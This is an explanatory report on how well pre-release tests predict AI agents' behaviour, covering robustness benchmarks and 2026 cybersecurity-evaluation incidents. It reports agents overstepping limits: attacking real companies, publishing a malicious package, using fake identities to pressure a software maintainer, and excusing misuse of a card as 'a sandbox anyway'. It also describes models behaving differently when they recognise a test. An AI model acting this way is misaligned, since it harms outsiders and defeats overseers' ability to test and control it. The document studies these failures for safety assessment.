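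The worst result came from the larger model. After training in the BabyAI grid world, its score on the WebShop shopping site fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list and could no longer choose valid actions without it.

This case was an outlier. Across both models, scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment. But the average gain outside the training environment was small, at 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with about 51 and 41 points inside it. A developer who sees a 40-point improvement in the training environment should probably expect only a few points elsewhere.

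### Websites that change after an agent has learned them

Many deployers never train a model, but they may still let an agent save what it has learned about a website as reusable skills, which are short programs or written procedures for tasks such as adding a product. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well such agents cope when the site changes, using 355 tasks across three systems, including the online shop software Magento. Agents using four methods learned skills on one version of each site, then attempted matching tasks on that version and on another version or visual theme.

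On both versions, the researchers also tried altering the structure of the pages and adding pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks. They checked by hand that every task could still be done. The average success rates of the four methods were:

| Condition | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| No further disturbance | 46% | 36% |
| Altered page structure | 41% | 29% |
| Blocking pop-ups | 22% | 15% |

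Rabanser and colleagues' ratio is 0.77 for the changed version alone, 0.47 for pop-ups alone, and 0.33 for the two together. The combined ratio is close to the product of the other two (0.77 × 0.47 = 0.36). An agent that handles a site upgrade fairly well may therefore fail most of its tasks if the upgraded site also shows pop-ups.

Outdated skills explain only a little of the loss. One of the four methods called a saved skill only about once in six tasks, and nearly three quarters of those calls worked, so most of its losses must have come from the agent's ordinary step-by-step handling of the page.

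Except for the interruptions, the changes to the sites in these experiments were in place before the agent started. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, kept changing the conditions while the agent worked. In their game, an agent must collect three keys on a grid and leave by a door. It sees only nearby squares, some of what it sees is wrong, and certain squares follow hidden rules. Conditions shift every 25 steps, and after 100 steps the agent's moves become less reliable.

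Five models played 50 games on each size of grid with all of these disturbances active. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, 50% on the smallest grid. GPT-5.2 fell from 48% on the smallest grid to 26% on the largest. The main results include no undisturbed games, so they don't separate the effect of the disturbances from the difficulty of the game itself. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones, but this may be partly luck, since GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5.2 on the largest grid by only two games out of 50.

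The models could use steps to look further or reveal hidden squares. The four stronger models did this mostly at the beginning and then mainly moved, even though conditions kept changing. A refund agent with the same habit would read the returns policy at the start of a long case and not check it again before issuing the refund.

### Size, training and the kind of change

Model size may explain some of the difference between these results, but clearly not all of it. Lv and colleagues tested a small model, while Rabanser and colleagues tested some of the strongest available and found that robustness generally improves with size. However, the BabyAI training that cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the shopping site raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score there from 15 to 28. The agents that struggled with pop-ups ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much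 more capable than the model that Lv and colleagues trained. None of these studies tested small and large models on the same full range of changes, so the effect of size remains uncertain.

Training also affects how much an agent loses, and the evidence for this is better because Lv and colleagues compared copies of one model. Training on worked examples in a single environment made the model more fragile, and trial and error did less damage. This may concern a shop more than the large AI companies, because training a small model on a few thousand past conversations is a cheap way to build a refund agent, and it resembles the procedure that produced the largest losses.

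How much agents lose probably depends most on the kind of change. Models of all sizes handled changes that left their next step valid, such as a renamed field or a different date format. They did badly when that step no longer worked, because a pop-up blocked it, the tool had become obsolete or another tool now had to run first. These agents found closing a pop-up much harder than learning new names for every field in a form, though a person would find it easier, so testers can't rank changes by how drastic they look.

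Rewording doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because some models did worse even though every valid step remained valid. Rewording can change how the agent interprets the task before it takes any steps.

### An agent that moved to another office

Controlled experiments rarely change the people an agent deals with, beyond how they type, but two trials with a vending machine did. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* that in 2025 Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small vending machine in its office at a profit, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month it had lost money.

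Anthropic repeated the trial months later with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The system did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but when it ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The trial had no control group, and one machine is too few to calculate a failure rate. The customers at the newspaper may also have tried harder to exploit the agent. Still, the job was the same, and the most obvious difference was the customers. Anthropic had improved the system after seeing what its own employees did to it, but those improvements apparently did not cover what a different group would try. Rabanser and colleagues' reworded requests would not reveal this problem, because they change how a customer writes but not what the customer wants.

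### What reduces the losses

The largest measured gains came from training on disturbed examples. Lv and colleagues went back to the copy trained on worked examples and changed the recipe, so that 30% of the examples contained a disturbance. Some had a tool give an unexpected reply, such as a redirection, followed by the right response to it. Some had a fatal error, after which the right response was to stop and say so. Others had renamed tools and reworded descriptions. The researchers also tried each type of disturbance alone:

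| Disturbances in training | Forbidden tool with familiar name | Obsolete tool | Reversed order | Refuses impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 points | −45 points | −28 points | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies | −30 | −3 | −27 | 2% |
| Fatal errors | −39 | −37 | −32 | 99% |
| Renamed tools | −15 | −34 | −11 | 2% |
| All three | −4 | −5 | −10 | 99.6% |

With all three types, the losses almost disappeared on two of the tests. The agent went from almost never refusing impossible tasks to almost always refusing them, and it still completed most of the solvable ones.

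The rows for single disturbances come closest in these studies to testing unforeseen change, since they show how well training on one type prepares an agent for others. It helped with some other types but not all. Practice with unexpected replies nearly eliminated the loss from an obsolete tool, but it didn't reduce the loss from a reversed order and barely increased refusals. Practice with renamed tools helped considerably with a reversed order, which a developer might not have predicted. A shop that trains its agent on payment errors can't assume the agent is also prepared for a new returns procedure.

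Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without using the specific variations in the test, but they chose the types of disturbance based on where they had seen the model fail. They also tried the remedy only with training from worked examples.

Agents can also be trained in several environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the shopping site and then on the crafting game. It scored slightly higher on the game than a model trained only on the game (82.5 against 80.9) and kept almost all of its skill at shopping. In environments outside the training set, performance depended more on which environments the model had trained in than on how many. A model trained only on the crafting game scored 38 on the shopping site, and training it on the grid world afterwards cut that score to 23.

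An agent can also learn about its environment after release. Chen and colleagues tested an exploration method that helped greatly on tasks spanning several websites, but much less on single sites. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 29% to 42% on a discussion forum and from 28% to 31% on a map site. It fell by three or four points on each of the other three sites, which included an online shop and its administration pages. Chen and colleagues argue that these sites already behave as a model predicts, so the notes from exploration add little and give the agent more text to read.

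Chen and colleagues report that the overall success rate rose from 30% to 35%. Weighting their figures for each site by the number of tasks gives a rise of less than one point, from 33.8% to 34.6%, because the agent did worse on the three largest groups of tasks. The method also improved success on a separate benchmark of tool calls from 55.5% to 64%. Exploration uses about 7 million tokens per website, and a shop would have to repeat it whenever the site changed enough to make the notes wrong. Exploration seems worthwhile for sites that behave in surprising ways, but it may be harmful for other sites.

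The simplest remedy is to check each action before taking it. Chen, Zhou and Li added a step in which the agent proposes up to two actions, looks for evidence that the current page allows them, and ranks them. With the same saved skills, average success across all six conditions rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. Success rose most for pop-ups on the original version of the sites, from 26.7% to 33.2%. The same agent had succeeded 52.8% of the time without pop-ups, so the check recovered about a quarter of the loss.

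### Changes that the experimenters chose

In all the controlled tests, the experimenters chose the changes, so none was truly unforeseen. They had little alternative, because they needed to know the right answer to grade the agent. Chen, Zhou and Li kept the goal, relevant objects, available functions and standard of success the same in every version of a task. When Lv and colleagues changed what a tool did, they updated its description. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka told the models in the instructions that observations might be misleading and the environment could shift.

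The results also don't show how often a deployed agent would meet such changes. Pop-ups cut the average success rate on the original sites from 46% to 22%, but if they appeared in only one case in 50, the overall rate would fall by about half a percentage point. If an update added one to every page, the rate would fall by the full 24 points. An experiment can measure the damage a change does, but estimating the overall loss also requires knowing how often the change occurs, which is unknown for an unforeseen change.

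None of these methods would detect the change when the warehouse starts to mark returned parcels as "delivered", because nothing signals it. A test written before the change would even score the agent's refusal as correct, because "delivered" used to mean that the customer had the goods.

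## How well have tests before release predicted agents' behaviour?

Experimenters cannot plan a truly unforeseen change, but one sometimes occurs in a controlled test by accident. In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute discovered that agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The testers had misjudged either the test environment or what the agents would do in it. The incidents are therefore rare evidence of how agents behave in unforeseen conditions, and of whether earlier tests had given any warning.

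### Four exercises with an open connection

Before it releases a Claude model, Anthropic measures how well the model can break into computers. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the agent receives a fictional story and a target machine, and must find secret information called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such exercises that went wrong, all built by an outside company called Irregular. According to its instructions, each model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the open internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from Irregular's exercises.

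The open connection was an unforeseen condition because both companies thought they had ruled it out, though neither had checked every route. Three of the four exercises also contained a second unforeseen condition, and the four models interpreted their situations differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company after failing to find the flag on its assigned machine. It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it in four runs. It took login details and several hundred rows of live data, and in one run deleted a user's account. In its July report, Anthropic said this incident had the most serious impact of the three then known.

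Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. All fifteen probably belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages, but the model then entered one company's live database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

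An unreleased research model lost its target partway through a test because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours. The model checked at length whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, realised that the task had become impossible, and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work. The model tried seven more times during the run, but it also entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

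Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past runs, after OpenAI disclosed a related incident on July 21. In that incident, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's first review missed the January run. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions. The early version of Opus 4.6 had reached the internet by the route the research model later used, so a careful reader of the January run could have found the open connection before the other three incidents.

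### From a configuration error to a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). On this account, the models' mistaken belief was arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

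By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were at fault too. It described two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm.

Much of the evidence came from replaying the runs after editing the information the model had seen. The model continues many times from a point shortly before a harmful action, while another model simulates the tools so that nothing real is at risk. A grader counts how often the model still takes the action. If the edit changes that rate, the model was responding to the edited information; otherwise, its stated view of that information probably did not drive the action.

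Researchers replayed Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs of a real internet, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

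Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when the record showed that the company had existed for years. Prohibiting access had a much larger effect. With a banner stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. With a note from the operator forbidding access, it fell to zero.

Replays also suggest that the research model's restraint in the original run owed more to luck than to a settled habit. When researchers restarted it at the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it might have stopped eventually in more of them. However, when it was allowed to give up, using a working command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

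The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns passed between the reminder and the model's next decision:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same instruction lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. A shop's testers could easily miss this decline if they state the rule about customer confirmation just before the agent decides on a refund, because the agent may then obey it nearly every time. In a real case, the rule may come at the top of the instructions, followed by forty turns of conversation and record-checking.

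The method has weaknesses. Each replay starts from a history in which the model has already gone some way towards the harmful act, so in some cases it may just be continuing what it had begun. The edited evidence may also look odd to the model. Anthropic trusts models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the written reasoning misled Anthropic in July, so replays seem a necessary check.

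### What the earlier tests had shown

Anthropic tests the alignment of every model before release. This auditing had found milder forms of both problems. In a simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 persuaded itself to fix prices after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic concedes that the auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic blames a gap in its tests, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The testers knew about each condition separately, since every realistic exercise contains some signs of reality and tasks often break. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of conditions. A shop may have tested its refund agent separately on a failed payment, a changed policy and an impatient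 customer, and still know little about what the agent does when all three occur together.

Alignment tests also played a part in Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the obstacle. The second was trained without these exercises and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

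Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned than its successors. In a later experiment, researchers went back to a point midway through training and added a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The version with the exercises had also done slightly better in Anthropic's earlier tests, but those tests mostly covered situations in which the two versions behaved alike, so the measured difference was too small to outweigh a clear gain in usability from leaving the exercises out.

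After the incidents, Anthropic built the missing test. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulates the environment and gives the agent a broken exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. A grader looks for severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The rates of roughly 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from this test. Anthropic warns against treating them as rates for real use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the result shows that a test before release could have revealed the problem if someone had thought of the right situation.

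### A second incident, with the internet switched on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI gave the agents internet access to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents unexpectedly took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of these runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

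In the worst of these cases, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had failed to foresee the agents' behaviour. With earlier models, it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its instructions did not forbid the agents to deceive outsiders, because such a rule had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside them.

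A shop can make the same mistake when it upgrades its refund agent. It may have given the old agent broad access to customer records because that agent never did anything unexpected with them. That history is evidence about the old agent, but a more capable replacement may use the records in ways the old one never tried.

AISI then recreated the worst case in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They started from the model's own summary of its earlier work. Long-running agents rely on such summaries when their full history no longer fits in memory. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and then either let the model carry on or asked it about its situation.

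As the researchers added clarifications, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After about four clarifications, it gave these answers more than half the time. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often acted against what they said when asked. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, they found a clear gap in three models.

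Asking an agent questions is an easy and common way to test it for certification. An assessor may ask a refund agent whether it can issue a refund without the customer's confirmation. The agent will probably say no and cite the right paragraph of the policy. This answer is evidence that the agent knows the rule, but much weaker evidence that it will follow the rule late in a long case, when only one action remains before it can close the ticket.

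A test's results can also depend on where it starts. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, AISI found that no model began sabotage unprompted. But when AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A test that always starts with a clean history would have missed this difference.

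### When a model recognises the test

The difficulty with all these simulations is that a model may recognise that someone is probably testing it, and may then behave differently from how it would in use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that bias test results in opposite directions. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated, and its actions can't hurt anyone, may act more recklessly than it would in use, so the test will overstate the danger. If it believes instead that testers are checking its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test will understate the danger. For example, a refund agent might notice that its customers are called Test 1, Test 2 and Test 3. It may approve claims carelessly if it concludes that the money isn't real, or check every claim twice if it concludes that someone is marking its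 honesty.

The size of the distortion follows from simple arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* the rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *m* the rate in the others. The test will show a rate of

*q* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*m*

In a hypothetical example, a refund agent recognises 90% of its test cases as tests and makes no improper refunds in them. It makes improper refunds in 5% of the rest, so its overall rate in testing is 0.5%. If the agent never suspects a test in real use and otherwise behaves the same, its real rate will be 5%, ten times the rate in testing.

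A tester could look only at runs in which the model did not recognise the test, but that requires knowing which runs those are. Researchers usually search the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but models do not write down everything that affects them. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true rate of recognition during the task could lie between these figures or outside them.

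Some models now question whether their environment is real so often that their test results are hard to use. In the same simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the recreated incident.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. The auditor has to invent every website, error message and person that the agent encounters, and Anthropic notes that the messages a language model writes for its simulated people can read as machine-written. More realism can also be dangerous. AISI connected its exercise to the real internet to make it more realistic, and its agents then targeted real people.

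Models also make the opposite mistake of taking real surroundings for a test. Mythos 5 did so on the open internet, and it may happen in daily work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. At that rate, a refund agent handling 10,000 cases a month would show such signs in 76 of them. Anthropic suspects that training contributes, because models practise mostly on simulated websites and applications and may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

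Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation isn't real. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation is still unsafe if it can't tell simulations from reality. Good behaviour is less trustworthy when the model recognises the test, so an assessor can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one.

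### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Whether newer models have improved depends on how much of their good behaviour comes from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that later Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. Anthropic credits better training, while AISI says the newer models may simply have recognised the test.

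The two organisations' simulations gave very different rates for the same models. AISI put eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful acts:

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
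| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Some of the difference comes from what each organisation counted, since delivering malicious code is the last stage of an attack and many runs stop earlier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of memory in about three quarters of AISI's runs, which probably lowered its score. Even so, the estimate of how often Opus 5 attacks outsiders when its task is impossible is about one in three from one simulation and one in a hundred from the other, so these simulations are more useful for comparing models than for forecasting rates.

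AISI bases its doubt on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test, while the more recent Claude models mentioned one much more often. In the recreated incident, Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, and the researchers think this is partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested. They conclude that they cannot be confident that the newer models are better aligned.

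The formula above gives how often a model would have to recognise the test for this explanation to hold. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs and almost never mentioned a test, so *m* is about 61%. If Opus 5 had the same *m* and always behaved well when it recognised the test, it would have to do so in about 98.4% of runs to bring its rate of attempted delivery down to 1%. Under the same assumptions, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to reach 0.3%. This is demanding but possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

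Anthropic supports its case with several comparisons. The experiment with extra alignment exercises is good evidence that training changed the model's behaviour. But Anthropic used simulations to measure the change, and the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising simulations.

The replays of the real incidents are harder to dismiss, because their histories come from the actual internet. When researchers restarted Mythos 5's run just before it committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But in replays of the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did so about three quarters of the time. Each replay lasted only one turn and began with another model's actions, so the replays are a limited guide to what the newer models would do on their own.

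Taken together, this evidence makes some real improvement likely, at least in Mythos 5.1, but its size remains unknown.

A low rate can have other causes. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios, but its stated reasons for stopping short were mainly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt delivery in an environment with fewer obstacles. Similarly, a refund agent would look safe in tests if the payment tool rejected its improper refunds, but those refunds could go through if somebody changed the tool's settings.

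### Testing on reproduced usage

The main remedy for evaluation awareness is deployment simulation, in which a developer tests a new model on reproduced real usage instead of invented scenarios. A shop could take last month's refund cases, remove everything the old agent did, and give the new agent the same opening messages. When the new agent looks up an order, a simulator returns the reply that the old agent received. If the new agent calls a tool that the old one never used, the simulator has to make up a plausible reply. A grader then counts how often the new agent does something wrong.

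Real cases contain the misspellings, missing details and odd requests that invented ones lack, so an agent has less reason to suspect a test. They also come in realistic proportions. A thousand recorded refund cases, for example, include failed payments at about the shop's usual rate. AISI's 100 scenarios show that some models will attack an outsider when the intended route fails, but they don't measure how often it does so in practice.

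Measurements support the first advantage. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), models suspected a test in reproduced cases at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. If a model suspects a test in 0.76% of real work, a ratio of 2.6 would mean about 2% of reproduced cases. The gap can be much larger with invented scenarios, as GPT-6 Astra's rate was 89% in AISI's. Those were hacking exercises, though, which probably invite more suspicion than everyday work does.

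A developer can also check the simulation's forecasts after release. Suppose the simulation predicts that the new refund agent will wrongly refuse 3 claims in 1,000. After release, the shop reviews a sample of real cases and finds that the agent wrongly refused 4 in 1,000. The actual rate was a third higher than predicted, so the shop knows how much to allow for next time. A purpose-written test rarely permits this comparison, because nobody can say which part of real use it represents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI exercise that forecast misaligned behaviour in this way, using its staff's work with its coding agent, Codex.

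The method is limited because past usage does not include environments that agents have yet to enter. If the shop has never let its agent handle warranty claims, it has no warranty cases to reproduce. If the warehouse starts marking returned parcels as "delivered" next month, the word will still have its old meaning in last month's records, so the new agent will pass even if it would misunderstand the new label.

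The tools can be as much of a problem as the requests. A simulator can return recorded replies only while the new agent does what the old one did. A more capable agent is likely to try things its predecessor did not, so the simulator has to generate new replies to its most surprising actions. Customers' behaviour also changes, since people who find that an agent can settle complicated disputes will bring it more of them.

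Records also help only if somebody understands them. By February 2026, Anthropic's records contained a run in which an agent used the unintended connection to enter a stranger's machine, but nobody recognised this until August. If Anthropic had replayed that run with a newer model, the result would still have depended on whether the grader identified the machine as real.

### From hacking exercises to ordinary use

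The incidents may be weak evidence of how an agent that handles refunds would behave. The agents had instructions to break into something, the testers had switched off safeguards that released models have, and many of the tasks had become impossible. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Its later investigation covers only cybersecurity exercises, so it offers no evidence about other work.

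Anthropic found that the missing filters, which are part of its released Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A separate check on individual actions, which ships with its coding product, would have stopped two of them. But the filters detect hacking, and they triggered almost at once, probably because the instructions described an attack. A refund agent that wrongly concludes that its payments aren't real does nothing that resembles hacking, so such a filter would probably not catch the mistake.

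There is less evidence from ordinary tasks, but it suggests the same weakness. Anthropic built simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and system administration that an agent could finish only by testing or crossing the boundary of its permitted area. No one had asked the agent to attack anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

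A similar pattern appeared in Mythos 5's training. In about one episode in 4,000, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a simulated website and excused it on the grounds that nothing was real. These episodes clustered in faulty tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but used it because it was in "a sandbox anyway". That task was in fact in a sandbox, but the refund agent, whose live payment service is labelled "sandbox", would reason the same way and be wrong.

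A few cases also come from outside hacking exercises. Anthropic (2026) reports that an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure them into changing their mind. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a routine exercise in filling out web pages. Neither case shows how often agents behave this way, and such stories reach the public because they are unusual.

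The percentages from the hacking exercises therefore should not be applied to other work, but the circumstances that produced them can arise there too. The agent cannot finish its task as given, there is another way to finish it, the limits on what the agent may do are unclear, and it has already taken many steps. A refund agent is in this position when the customer's card has expired, the policy allows refunds only to the original card, and the agent can issue vouchers or edit payment details.

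Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. A shop could partly answer this from its own records by counting the cases its agent could not complete as instructed and reading what the agent did next.

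## What can be proved about an agent before it is released?

Statisticians can turn the number of test failures into a guarantee about later use if the test cases and the later cases come from the same source. Under weaker assumptions, the guarantees are looser or depend on facts that nobody can measure before release.

### When use matches the tests

Suppose a developer draws *n* cases at random from a shop's real traffic, and the refund agent handles all of them correctly. Its true failure rate *p* is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer can rule out any failure rate that would have made a clean run very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate that remains possible satisfies

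(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes 3,000 trials without failing, the rule of three lets the developer state with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.1% of cases. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

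The assumption of independence is easy to violate. If the 3,000 trials are 100 cases run 30 times each, and the agent's success depends mostly on the case, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%. The bound also fails if the developer fixes each error and reruns the same cases until no errors remain, because the agent is then fitted to those cases.

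Choosing among versions causes a similar problem. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 test cases without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, each on fresh cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer will want to release that one.

The grader also has to notice failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles. The agent also has to behave the same way in tests as it does in use, and it may not if it can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

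### Very low failure rates

The number of trials grows in proportion to how rare the failures must be. A shop with 100 refund cases a day would need:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years |

A wrong refund costs little enough that an error rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable. Machines that can kill people need a much lower failure rate, which takes far more testing to demonstrate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people at no higher a rate than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To demonstrate a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence, the cars would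 have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That calculation assumes perfect driving. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, for a regulator to estimate that rate to within 20%. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an acceptable rate.

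Software engineers had met the same difficulty earlier with aircraft, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is

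*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. An observer must watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

Other evidence, such as a good record with earlier products, could in principle make up the difference. But if a company has built ten similar systems and all ten met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of only 11/12 that the next one will. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so the developer must run the repaired program for a long time again to be confident in it. A provider that replaces an agent's model every few months would need to do the same for each release.

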